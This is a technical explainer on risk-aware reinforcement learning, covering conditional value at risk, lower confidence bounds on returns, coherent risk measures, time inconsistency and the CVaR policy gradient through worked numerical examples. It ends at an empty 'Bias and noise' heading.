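# Risk-aware reinforcement learning with conditional value at risk and lower confidence bounds on returns

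## Two kinds of risk that expected reward ignores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, guided by a numerical reward. The standard objective is to maximize the total reward averaged over many attempts. However, a policy with a high average can still lead to rare disasters, and an average estimated from a few attempts can be badly wrong. Risk-aware reinforcement learning uses conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes, to account for rare disasters. It uses a lower confidence bound, a deliberately cautious estimate computed from data, to account for the error that comes from having few attempts.

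### Learning by trial and error

The program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each step the agent observes the environment's state, takes an action and receives a reward. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability. One complete attempt is an episode, and the episode's sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory, written τ. The return is the total reward of one trajectory, often with later rewards counting for less:

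R(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Chance enters through the environment and through the policy, so the same policy produces a different return each time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the usual goal: find the policy with the highest expected return, E[R]. The rest of the distribution of returns plays no part in that goal.

Policy gradient methods pursue it directly. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, for instance the weights of a neural network, and the agent repeatedly nudges them in the direction that raises the expected return J(θ). That direction is

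∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where aₜ and sₜ are the action and state at step t. The formula takes three steps. The expected return is a sum over trajectories of probability times return, and only the probabilities depend on θ. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the whole expression back into an average that the agent can estimate by running episodes. Finally, the logarithm of a trajectory's probability splits into terms for the environment and terms for the policy, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not contain θ. So the agent needs no model of the environment. It runs some episodes and shifts probability towards the actions that preceded high returns. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives this account of REINFORCE, one of the earliest algorithms of the kind.

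An agent of this sort learns only about actions that it tries, so it needs to explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that seem less than ideal given what the agent currently knows, but that teach it about its environment. One common method, ε-greedy exploration, picks a random action with a small probability ε. In an Atari game, the worst result is a lost life or a lower score, but a robot helicopter that explores this way may fly into the ground, and the fictional cleaning robot that the paper uses as its running example may experiment with mopping by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers can hard-code a rule against each accident they foresee, such as making the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when there are few possible accidents and the engineers know all of them.

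### When the odds are known

Suppose policy A returns 10 in 95% of episodes and crashes in the other 5%, returning −100. Policy B returns 4 in every episode of the same task. The expected return of A is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, compared with 4 for B, so A ranks higher.

Suppose an agent controls only p, the probability of following A rather than B in a given episode. Its expected return is 4 + 0.5p. The slope is positive everywhere, so an ordinary policy gradient pushes p towards 1, and the agent ends up crashing in one episode out of twenty. The learning algorithm has worked correctly, because the designer asked for the highest average return and A provides it.

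To ask for something else, the designer needs a number that describes the bad end of the distribution. Pick a risk level α, the fraction of worst outcomes that matter. The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of the return:

VaR(α) = the smallest z for which P(R ≤ z) ≥ α.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst α of outcomes. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, write it as E[R | R ≤ VaR(α)], on the assumption that the return varies continuously. The assumption matters, because policy A has only two possible returns and the formula breaks on it. At α = 0.1 the crashes fill only half of the worst tenth, so VaR(0.1) is 10. Every return is at most 10, and the conditional average is therefore just the ordinary mean, 4.5. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*,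 use an integral that covers both cases. They write it for losses; for returns it becomes

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR(u) du.

For A, VaR(u) is −100 while u is at most 0.05 and 10 after that. At α = 0.1 this gives

CVaR(0.1) = (0.05 × (−100) + 0.05 × 10) / 0.1 = −45.

B has a CVaR of 4 at every level. At α = 0.1 this is much higher than the alternative's CVaR, so a designer who maximises CVaR at that level picks B.

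The same number has a second reading, which Löhr and colleagues also give: CVaR is the lowest expected return that anyone can produce by reweighting the outcomes, provided that no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely as before. At α = 0.1 the crash may become ten times as likely, 50% instead of 5%, and the expected return is then again −45. At α = 1 no reweighting is possible and CVaR is the ordinary mean. In this example A stays ahead of B only when α is above about 0.92, so even mild aversion to risk reverses the choice. (CVaR is one of several risk measures a designer could use, each with its own faults.)

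### When the odds are unknown

So far we have assumed that the 5% crash probability is known, but it usually isn't. Suppose an operator runs A twenty times. The probability of seeing no crash is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. In that case every recorded return is 10, so the sample mean is 10. The sample CVaR is also 10 at every risk level, because giving crashes more weight has no effect when their estimated probability is zero. The operator would need 59 runs for the probability of seeing no crash to fall below 5%.

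What the operator needs here is a lower confidence bound (LCB) on the expected return. This is a number L, computed from the data, that satisfies

P( L ≤ E[R] ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the error probability that the operator is willing to accept. The probability refers to the data, which could have come out differently: if the operator collected a fresh set of trials many times over, L would exceed the true mean in at most a fraction δ of them. The bound turns into a rule for action once there is something to compare it with. Let B be the baseline policy, the one already in use, with a known return of 4. The operator switches to A only if L is above 4.

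There are many ways to compute L. Hoeffding's inequality gives one that holds for any independent returns within a known range of width b:

L = (sample mean) − b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of trials. With twenty clean trials, δ = 0.05 and b = 110 (from −100 to 10), the margin is 110 × 0.274, or about 30. The bound is therefore about −20, and the operator keeps B.

A t-test, the usual choice in applied statistics, gives a very different bound because its margin is proportional to the sample standard deviation. Twenty identical returns have a standard deviation of zero, so the margin is also zero and the bound is 10, more than double the true mean of 4.5. This happens in 36% of sets of twenty trials, although the operator asked for an error rate of 5%. The t-test assumes that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed, which is not true when n is small and a large loss is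 possible but rare.

Hoeffding's bound avoids the mistake because it uses the range of possible returns, so somebody had to know beforehand that a return of −100 was possible. The bound is very wide, though sharper ones exist. The operator also has to run A twenty times before finding out whether running A is wise. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh point out in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015) that executing a bad policy can be costly or dangerous, and they list automatic dosing of the anaesthetic propofol among the applications that such concerns hold back. They instead compute the bound from trajectories that other policies generated, reweighting them by importance sampling.

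### More data does not remove the crash

As the operator collects more data, Hoeffding's margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the sample mean settles at 4.5, the bound reaches 4 when the margin falls to 0.5, which takes about 72,500 trials. If those trials use A, about 3,600 of them will be crashes. With unlimited data, the bound rises to 4.5 and the operator replaces B with A.

This decision is right by the operator's own rule. An LCB on the expected return guards against misestimating the average, and by now the operator has enough data to estimate it accurately. Policy A still crashes as often as before. An operator who cannot accept a loss of 100 in one episode out of twenty needs CVaR or another measure of the tail, however much data there is. CVaR does not correct for having too little data. An operator who estimates it from twenty trials without a crash gets 10 for A and 4 for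 B, and so picks A even though it sometimes crashes.

Löhr and colleagues demonstrate this second failure in a small simulated driving task. A short route to the target crosses three hazardous cells of a map and ends in a crash in about 27% of drives, but still earns a higher average reward than a longer, safe detour. The agents planned from a fixed data set that covered the safe cells well but held only a few observations of each hazardous one. An agent that maximised expected reward always took the short route. An agent that optimised CVaR under its best estimate of the crash probabilities also drove into the hazard for as long as the data contained no crash, because it had estimated the danger at zero. A third agent optimised CVaR against the whole range of crash probabilities that the data left plausible. It never crashed, however few the observations, but it always took the detour and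 so gave up the short route's higher average reward. The map is simple, but the comparison is clean because the second and third agents differed only in how they treated uncertainty about the crash probabilities. Löhr and colleagues write that neither a tail-averse objective nor an allowance for ignorance suffices alone.

*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) uses the common names for the two kinds of risk: aleatoric uncertainty is the inherent randomness of returns, and epistemic uncertainty comes from insufficient exploration and limited knowledge. Collecting more data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

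### Harm during training and harm after it

CVaR and LCBs mainly address the risk of the final policy and do not make training safe. An agent that learns from its worst trajectories must first produce some bad ones, which is harmless in a simulator but dangerous on a real road. Computing an LCB from existing logs causes no new harm, but it does not restrict what the agent tries while learning the new policy.

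The gap between the two phases can be large. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues tracked four methods over 500 million training steps. Each method is designed to keep the expected cost of unsafe behaviour within a fixed budget. In one task, a humanoid robot has to move forward without breaking a speed limit. All four methods were within budget at the end, but three had exceeded it along the way. One of them, P3O, had the largest excess, which averaged more than the budget itself over training. The fourth method stayed within budget throughout but barely learned the task. In two navigation tasks, every method noticeably exceeded the budget. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent must discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them. The budget applies to average cost, so the results do not show how bad the worst episodes were.

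### The problem as stated in 2016

Amodei and colleagues discussed both lines of work in one paragraph on safe exploration in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Among objectives that are better than expected reward at preventing rare catastrophes, they singled out an early version of the CVaR policy gradient by Tamar, Glassner and Mannor. They also mentioned the work of Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh as a way to make a policy update that is good with high probability. They wrote that nobody had yet tested the risk-sensitive objectives with deep neural networks, but that this should be possible in principle for some of them, including the CVaR gradient. Their remark did not cover the confidence bounds.

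The grouping is a little loose, because most of what either method offers concerns the finished policy and not the exploration that led to it. A page later, Amodei and colleagues cite the confidence-bound paper again for limiting the probability of a huge negative reward, but a bound on the mean limits that probability only weakly. If the best possible return is 10 and the lower bound on the mean is 4, crashes worth −100 can still make up to about 5.5% of episodes, and policy A meets this bound.

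Risk-aware objectives have since been extended to deep networks. Later work brought CVaR into deep reinforcement learning through distributional value functions, which are networks that predict the whole distribution of returns instead of its mean, according to *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026). Some systems now handle the two kinds of uncertainty with separate components. The autonomous driving system in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) applies CVaR to the randomness of surrounding traffic. To estimate uncertainty from limited knowledge, it uses an ensemble of networks whose disagreement indicates that the learned policy is unreliable.

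## Choosing the risk measure and the risk level

Besides CVaR, a designer who wants to avoid disasters can use variance, VaR, entropic risk or the worst case. These measures can lead to different choices even in a simple case where option A returns 10 in 95% of episodes but crashes and returns −100 in the other 5%, while option B always returns 4.

| Measure (higher is better) | What it penalises | Coherent? | A | B |
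|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | a low average | yes | 4.5 | 4 |
| Mean − 0.01 × variance | any spread, upward or downward | no | −1.2 | 4 |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | a low quantile | no | 10 | 4 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | every outcome, with exponentially more weight on bad ones | no | 0.45 | 4 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | a low average over the worst tenth | yes | −45 | 4 |
| Worst case | the single worst outcome | yes | −100 | 4 |

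The entropic value is −(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)], where a larger β means more aversion to risk. A ranks first only under the mean and VaR. VaR would still be 10 even if each crash reduced the return by a million.

### What coherence requires

Variance has the opposite fault, since it penalises unexpectedly high returns. Suppose policy C returns 4 or 304 with equal chance. Its mean is 154 and its variance 22,500, so it scores −71 on the table's second measure. B scores higher, at 4, even though C never returns less than B.

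Four mathematicians working on finance, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath, drew up conditions in 1999 that exclude such results. They called a measure that meets all of them coherent. For returns, a coherent measure ρ satisfies:

- Monotonicity: if R is at least R′ in every outcome, then ρ(R) ≥ ρ(R′).
- Translation invariance: ρ(R + c) = ρ(R) + c for any fixed amount c.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(kR) = kρ(R) for any k ≥ 0.
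- Superadditivity: ρ(R + R′) ≥ ρ(R) + ρ(R′). Papers written in costs reverse the sign and call this subadditivity.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue for the same conditions in robotics. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible losses. A guaranteed extra cost of 100 should add 100 to the deposit, and measuring costs in cents instead of dollars should change only the deposit's units. The deposit for two robots together should be no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails.

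VaR violates this last condition. If two robots follow A independently and α = 0.08, each robot's return has a VaR of 10, and the two VaRs sum to 20. But at least one robot crashes in 9.75% of joint episodes, so the VaR of their combined return is −90. CVaR satisfies the condition in this example. It is −58.75 for each robot alone, which sums to −117.5, and about −93 for their combined return.

Entropic risk is not positively homogeneous. If the designer divides every reward by ten and leaves β at 0.01, A is worth 0.42 and B is worth 0.40, so changing the units reverses the choice. Entropic value at risk, a related measure, avoids this by optimizing over β at a given risk level. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) lists it with CVaR among the coherent measures.

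The mean and the worst case are also coherent, but they are the two extremes. Majumdar and Pavone remark that an autonomous car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. They also report that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk. In their argument, they assume that costs are in money. Many reinforcement learning rewards are arbitrary scores that an engineer has tuned until training works, and the case for homogeneity and superadditivity is weaker for these scores, though monotonicity is hard to give up in any setting.

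### Two other ways to write CVaR

Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR is the solution of a small maximization problem:

CVaR(α) = max over y of { y − E[(y − R)⁺] / α }

Here (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so E[(y − R)⁺] is the average shortfall below a target y. Raising y by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and P(R < y) times that amount to the average shortfall. This increases the whole expression as long as P(R < y) is below α, so the best target is VaR(α). For A at α = 0.1, the best target is 10. The return falls short of it by 110 in 5% of episodes, so the average shortfall is 5.5 and the CVaR is 10 − 5.5/0.1 = −45, as in the table. This form is useful because once y is fixed, the rest of the problem is an ordinary expectation.

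The dual form puts the reweighting reading of CVaR into symbols, with ξ as the factor by which an adversary multiplies each outcome's probability:

CVaR(α) = min over ξ of E[ξR], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extended this to sequential decisions. The adversary may multiply the transition probabilities at every step, as long as the product of the multipliers along any trajectory is at most 1/α. At α = 0.1, the adversary can make one transition ten times as likely, or two transitions about 3.2 times as likely each. Chow and colleagues proved that the CVaR of the return equals the expected return against the worst such adversary.

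A policy with a good CVaR is therefore also robust to a simulator whose probabilities are somewhat wrong. This robustness doesn't cover a type of crash that the simulator leaves out, because the reweighting affects only events that already have some probability, as Godbout and Durand (2025) note in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*.

### Objective or constraint, and at what level

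CVaR can be the quantity that the agent maximises, or it can be a limit on an agent that maximises something else. Prashanth (2018), in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, takes the second course. Written for returns, the problem is to maximise E[R] subject to CVaR(α) of R′ ≥ K. R and R′ may measure different things, such as a delivery robot's earnings and the damage it causes. The usual method combines the two into

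E[R] + λ (CVaR(α) − K)

The algorithm updates the policy parameters to increase this expression. The multiplier λ grows while the agent violates the constraint and shrinks when the agent satisfies it with slack. Prashanth proves convergence only to a locally optimal policy, because finding the global optimum is intractable even when variance is the risk measure.

Suppose an agent follows A with probability p and B otherwise. For small p, the mean is 4 + 0.5p and CVaR(0.1) is 4 − 52p. An agent that maximises CVaR sets p to 0. An agent that maximises the mean while keeping CVaR at or above 0 sets p to about 0.077, which raises its mean to 4.04 and makes it crash about once in 260 episodes. The constraint is the better choice for a designer who can specify the lowest tolerable CVaR, but in this example it raises the mean by only 0.04.

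The designer must also choose which quantity's tail to measure. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) minimises the CVaR of the cost in a single period of a system that runs indefinitely, with machine replacement and energy storage as test cases. This controls how often expensive periods occur and how expensive they are. It does not distinguish isolated bad periods from a long run of them, so it is the wrong objective for an operator who would go bankrupt after ten bad days in a row.

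CVaR approaches the worst case as the risk level α approaches 0, but a lower level is not always more useful. Suppose an engineer halves A's crash rate to 2.5%. At α = 0.1, CVaR improves from −45 to −17.5. At α = 0.01, it stays at −100 because crashes still make up all of the worst 1% of outcomes. When α is far below the frequency of an accident, an agent maximizing CVaR therefore gains nothing from making the accident rarer until its frequency falls below α.

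Human behaviour doesn't provide a standard value for α either. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) fitted a CVaR model to the choices of 792 people in a two-stage reward task. For about 40% of the people, the model explained their choices better than one based on averages, and many in that group had an α below 0.2. A designer who does not want to choose a single level can use a spectral risk measure, which is a weighted average of CVaR over several levels. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) develops training methods for spectral risk measures.

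### Why the best policy needs a memory

All of this treats the return as a single random number. An agent that acts several times faces a further difficulty. Suppose the first step pays +10 or −10 with equal chance. The agent may then stop, or take a gamble that pays +12 or −10 with equal chance. At α = 0.5 its four plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Possible returns | CVaR(0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Never gamble | 10 (half), −10 (half) | −10 |
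| Always gamble | 22, 2, 0, −20 (a quarter each) | −10 |
| Gamble only after a win | 22, 0 (a quarter each), −10 (half) | −10 |
| Gamble only after a loss | 10 (half), 2, −20 (a quarter each) | −9 |

Every rule that ignores the first result gives −10, even one that tosses a coin to decide whether to gamble. The best plan has to depend on the first result, because that result determines which outcomes are in the worst half. After a loss, both outcomes of the gamble are in the worst half, so only their average matters, and the gamble adds 1 on average. After a win, stopping secures a return of 10, which is outside the worst half, whereas gambling could reduce the return to 0, which would be in the worst half.

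If the agent loses 10 and then applies CVaR(0.5) afresh to what remains, it values the gamble at −10 and stopping at 0, so it refuses the gamble that its original plan required. Its CVaR for the whole episode is then −10. This time inconsistency comes from using the same α at both steps. Under the original plan, the agent should judge the gamble by its mean, which is CVaR at α = 1.

Gagne and Dayan give a similar example at α = 0.1, in which an agent initially prefers a plan worth 0.7 to one worth 0 but abandons the preferred plan at the second stage. They call the version in which the agent keeps to its initial plan precommitted CVaR. This is the same as static CVaR, the CVaR of the whole trajectory's return evaluated from the start.

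Entropic risk avoids the problem because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the reward already earned becomes a common factor and cannot change the ranking of the remaining options. Liang and Luo (2022), in *Bridging Distributional And Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning With Provable Regret Bounds*, use this property to optimise entropic risk by dynamic programming, the standard method of working out the best action one step at a time. Some designers may accept a measure that depends on the units of reward because it can be optimised this way.

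### Adding the accumulated reward to the state

Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that an agent can optimize static CVaR using only the current state and the reward accumulated so far, rather than its whole history. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, describe the procedure for returns. It starts with a fixed target y and finds the policy with the smallest average shortfall below y, with the agent tracking how much more it needs to reach the target. It then resets y to the α-quantile of that policy's return and repeats these steps until nothing changes.

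In the gamble, the right target is y = 2. After a win, the agent has 10 and stops, because stopping leaves no shortfall and gambling leaves an average shortfall of 1. After a loss, it gambles, because stopping leaves a shortfall of 12 and gambling leaves either 0 or 22, an average of 11. The average shortfall across both cases is 5.5, so the CVaR at level 0.5 is 2 − 5.5/0.5 = −9.

The result depends on the starting target. If the procedure starts from y = −10, the policy that never gambles has no shortfall and its lower 0.5-quantile is again −10, so the procedure stops there with the inferior plan. Searching over y directly is safer. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) formulate the problem this way in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, with an outer search over y and an inner search over policies.

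The extra variable is continuous, so even a small problem has infinitely many states. Lim and Malik point out that a learning agent may have to experience the same transition many times under different targets. The agent also receives no reward until the end of the episode, when it learns its shortfall. Muni and colleagues also found that the only bounded solution to the usual recursion is a value function that is zero everywhere, which gives no basis for choosing an action.

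Their remedy rewards the agent at each step for the reduction in its shortfall. With a target of 2, an agent that loses 10 and then wins 12 gets −10 followed by +12, instead of one reward at the end. The optimal policy stays the same. Muni and colleagues prove that the new recursion converges to the right answer from any bounded starting point, and that rounding the extra variable to a grid causes an error that shrinks as the grid gets finer. A single run covers all risk levels, since each level corresponds to a different starting target.

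Many practitioners leave the extra variable out. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes the common approach as a policy gradient on static CVaR with a policy that sees only the current state. This is simpler, but if the state does not reveal the first result of the gamble, the policy cannot do better than −10.

### A decomposition that fails for choosing policies

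Chow and colleagues tried to avoid the unbounded extra variable by tracking the current risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. When the adversary multiplies the probability of the next state by ξ, it uses part of its budget, and the level changes from α to αξ. Write C(s, α) for the CVaR at level α of the return from state s onward. Without discounting,

C(s, α) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) [ r(s′) + C(s′, αξ(s′)) ]

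where the sum runs over possible next states s′ and r(s′) is the reward for reaching s′. This equation is exact for a fixed policy. In the gamble, the adversary doubles the probability of the initial loss, which makes it certain and raises the level from 0.5 to 1. From there CVaR is the plain average, so the plan to gamble after a loss is worth −10 + 1 = −9.

Chow and colleagues then used the equation to find the best policy by choosing the best action separately for each state and risk level. Several later algorithms adopted this method. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that it can give the wrong answer no matter how finely the risk levels are divided.

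Their counterexample has one decision and uses α = 0.5. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, a risky action returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, and a safe action returns 0. The second state always returns 10. The CVaR for the whole problem is −14 with the risky action and 0 with the safe one. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

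The decomposition is wrong because it lets the agent choose its action after the adversary picks a reweighting, when in the actual problem the agent chooses first and the adversary then finds the worst reweighting. If the adversary puts all its weight on the first state, the agent takes the risky action, whose average is 40. If the adversary puts less weight there, the agent takes the safe action. The adversary's best choice is a weight of 0.6, which yields 4, but no actual policy can switch actions in response to the reweighting. The two actions also look equally good at that weight, so an agent that breaks the tie the wrong way gets −14.

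Godbout and Durand proved that the value reported for a policy is never below the policy's true static CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also constructed a problem in which no single policy that responds to the current risk level is optimal for every starting level, and they advise training for a chosen level instead. This does not conflict with the all-levels result of Muni and colleagues, because Godbout and Durand's result concerns the risk-level method, while Muni and colleagues track accumulated reward. Hau and colleagues confirm that methods based on accumulated reward remain correct. They also prove that a similar decomposition does work for VaR, and Luo and Delage use this property to help with CVaR training.

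### Choosing each action by its CVaR

In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns the whole distribution of future returns for each action, so it can choose the action with the highest CVaR. Lim and Malik showed with small counterexamples that this rule optimises neither static nor iterated CVaR, even when the best policy needs no memory.

In one example that fits their construction, α = 0.4 and half of all episodes end at once with a reward of 1. In the other half, the agent chooses between a sure 0.01 and a coin flip for 1 or 0. At the moment of choice, the flip has a CVaR of 0 because half of its outcomes are 0, so the agent takes the 0.01. The static CVaR of the episode is then 0.01. If the agent always flipped, only a quarter of all episodes would return 0, and the static CVaR would be 0.375.

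In a second task, the agent chooses at the start between a guaranteed 0.01 and a gamble that pays 1 unless two successive coin flips both fail. Under the rule, the agent picks the gamble, whose distribution has a CVaR of 0.375. Under iterated CVaR, it takes the guaranteed 0.01, because the gamble's value is 0 after one failed flip and therefore also 0 at the start.

Lim and Malik propose choosing actions by their average shortfall below a moving target, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method, while storing only one distribution per state and action. They justify this for problems where some memoryless policy is optimal, but leave open whether the learning process always converges.

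### What iterated CVaR offers

Iterated CVaR gives up on the distribution of the whole return and applies CVaR at every step to the value of the next one:

D(s, a) = CVaR(α) of [ r + γ max over a′ of D(s′, a′) ]

Iterating CVaR at each step restores what static CVaR lacks. The values follow an ordinary recursion, a memoryless policy is optimal, and the agent always sticks to its plan. In the two-step gamble, it plans to stop after either result and does so. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that iterate static ones, so an agent that wants consistency without tracking the past has little choice but to use one of these.

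The drawback of iterated CVaR is that α no longer refers to a fraction of episodes. Consider ten independent steps, each with a reward of +1 or −1 with equal chance, and α = 0.5. The static CVaR of the total is about −2.5, the average over the worse half of episodes. Iterated CVaR takes the worse half at every step and gives −10, a total that occurs on average once in 1,024 episodes. Chow and colleagues explain that iterated CVaR is so conservative because the worst can happen at each step, whereas the adversary in static CVaR has to spread one budget over the whole trajectory. In an example by Gagne and Dayan, an agent with α = 0.1 accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

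Iterated CVaR can also be higher than static CVaR. Suppose an agent earns 1 only if it passes two stages, each with probability 0.9. At α = 0.85, the static CVaR is 0.776 and the iterated value is 0.779. The difference is tiny, but it shows that iterated CVaR is not always a lower bound on static CVaR. There is also no fixed conversion between the static and iterated risk levels, because the result depends on how many steps the randomness is spread over, so an engineer who makes a robot act twice as often may have to choose α again.

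## Estimating the CVaR gradient from sampled trajectories

Static CVaR has no simple step-by-step recursion, but an agent can still improve it by gradient ascent, as an ordinary policy gradient improves the expected return. To do this, it must estimate the gradient of CVaR from the episodes it has run. Earlier formulas for this gradient came from problems such as portfolio selection, where an investor's choices affect the payoff but usually not the prices of the assets. But a policy changes the probabilities of the trajectories. Tamar and colleagues derived a formula for this case in 2015, and Luo and Delage still used the resulting method, the CVaR policy gradient (CVaR-PG), as their starting point in 2026.

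### Deriving the formula

The score of a trajectory, S(τ), is the direction in which to move the policy's parameters θ to make that trajectory more likely:

S(τ) = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ and chooses action 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and action 2 otherwise. Each step adds 1 − p to the score if the agent takes action 1, and −p if it takes action 2, so the average contribution is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. Scores average zero under any policy, because making some trajectories more likely must make others less likely.

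Now let f(z) be the probability density of the return, q the VaR at level α, and −b the lowest possible return. Two equations describe the tail. The first fixes its probability and the second defines CVaR as its average:

∫ f(z) dz = α, with z from −b to q

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ z f(z) dz, with z from −b to q

A change in θ alters both f and q. When an integral has a moving upper limit, its derivative has two parts: the change in the integrand, and a boundary term equal to the integrand at the limit times the speed of the limit. Differentiating both equations gives

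∫ ∇f(z) dz + f(q) ∇q = 0

∇CVaR(α) = (1/α) [ ∫ z ∇f(z) dz + q f(q) ∇q ]

The boundary term in the second line is awkward, because it contains the density at a single point and the unknown speed of the quantile. The first line removes it, since it says that f(q)∇q equals −∫∇f(z) dz. Substituting this leaves

∇CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ (z − q) ∇f(z) dz

The last step is the same as for the ordinary policy gradient. Since ∇f equals f times ∇ log f, the integral becomes an average over the tail. The agent rarely knows the density of its return, but it can compute the score of a trajectory from its own policy. Tamar and colleagues prove that the score can take the place of ∇ log f, by the same argument with a multidimensional version of the differentiation rule:

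∇CVaR(α) = E[ (R(τ) − q) · S(τ) | R(τ) ≤ q ]

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives a shorter derivation, which Luo and Delage mention. With the target y fixed, the formula's policy gradient is (1/α) E[1{R < y}(R − y)S(τ)], so only trajectories with returns below y contribute. At the best y, which is the VaR, a small change in y has no first-order effect on CVaR, so the agent can treat y as a constant when it differentiates.

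### Why the baseline must be the VaR

In an ordinary policy gradient, subtracting any constant, called a baseline, from the return leaves the expected gradient unchanged because scores average zero. Practitioners often use the average return as the baseline, which reduces noise.

Scores do not usually average zero within the tail. Their average there measures how fast a change in the policy would push more probability below the threshold. The choice of baseline therefore affects the expected gradient estimate, and only the VaR, q, gives the correct gradient. This is because the tail must always contain exactly α of the probability. If the agent makes a trajectory with a return of −20 slightly rarer, trajectories from just above the threshold, with returns of about q, replace the lost probability in the tail. The gain per unit of probability replaced is q − (−20), so the baseline has to be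 q.

Applying an ordinary policy gradient to the worst fraction α of trajectories leaves out this baseline. Tamar and colleagues show that the resulting estimate stays wrong however many trajectories the agent samples, and that the error can be arbitrarily large. In their example, the return is normally distributed with mean θ and variance 1, and α = 0.5. Raising θ by 1 raises every return by 1, so the true gradient of CVaR is 1. Without the baseline, the estimate converges to 1 − 0.8θ, which points the wrong way once θ is above about 1.25. (Their appendix has the opposite sign on θ, which would make the estimate point the wrong way at negative values instead.) When θ is 10, even the worst trajectories nearly all have positive returns. The estimate multiplies their scores by these positive numbers, so following it makes those trajectories more likely.

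The baseline would be unnecessary if the policy had no influence on how likely each case was. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (Wang, Lin and Zhou, 2025) applies CVaR to uncertainty about the environment's transition probabilities. Existing data determine how plausible each candidate model is, and the policy affects only the loss under each model, so the gradient is the plain average of the loss gradients over the worst models.

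### The algorithm on ten trajectories

Each update of CVaR-PG has four steps:

1. Run the current policy N times and record the return and score of each trajectory.
2. Sort the returns and take the ⌈αN⌉-th lowest as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
3. For each trajectory at or below the threshold, multiply its score by its return minus the threshold.
4. Add these products, divide by αN, and move θ a small step in the resulting direction.

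Suppose ten trajectories return −20, −8, 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 12, and α = 0.2. The threshold is the second-lowest return, −8. The worst trajectory gets a weight of −20 − (−8) = −12, and the second-worst gets −8 − (−8) = 0. Dividing by αN = 2 gives an update of −6 times the score of the worst trajectory. The table compares this with an ordinary policy gradient that uses the average return, 2.5, as its baseline.

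| Return | −20 | −8 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient: factor on the score | −2.25 | −1.05 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| CVaR-PG: factor on the score | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One trajectory determines the whole CVaR-PG update. The trajectory at the threshold always has a weight of zero, so at most αN − 1 trajectories contribute when αN is a whole number. If the engineer had sampled five trajectories at α = 0.2, the threshold would have been the worst return, and the update would always have been zero.

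The weights are also never positive. CVaR-PG makes bad trajectories less likely and shifts probability to the other actions the policy could have taken in the same states. It never reinforces a good trajectory directly. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting problem blindness to success.

Adding 30 to every return should not change the update, because it raises the CVaR of every policy by 30. The threshold rises to 22 and the worst return to 10, so the worst trajectory's weight is still −12. Without the baseline, the two worst trajectories would get factors of 5 and 11, and the update would make those trajectories more likely.

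### Bias and noise

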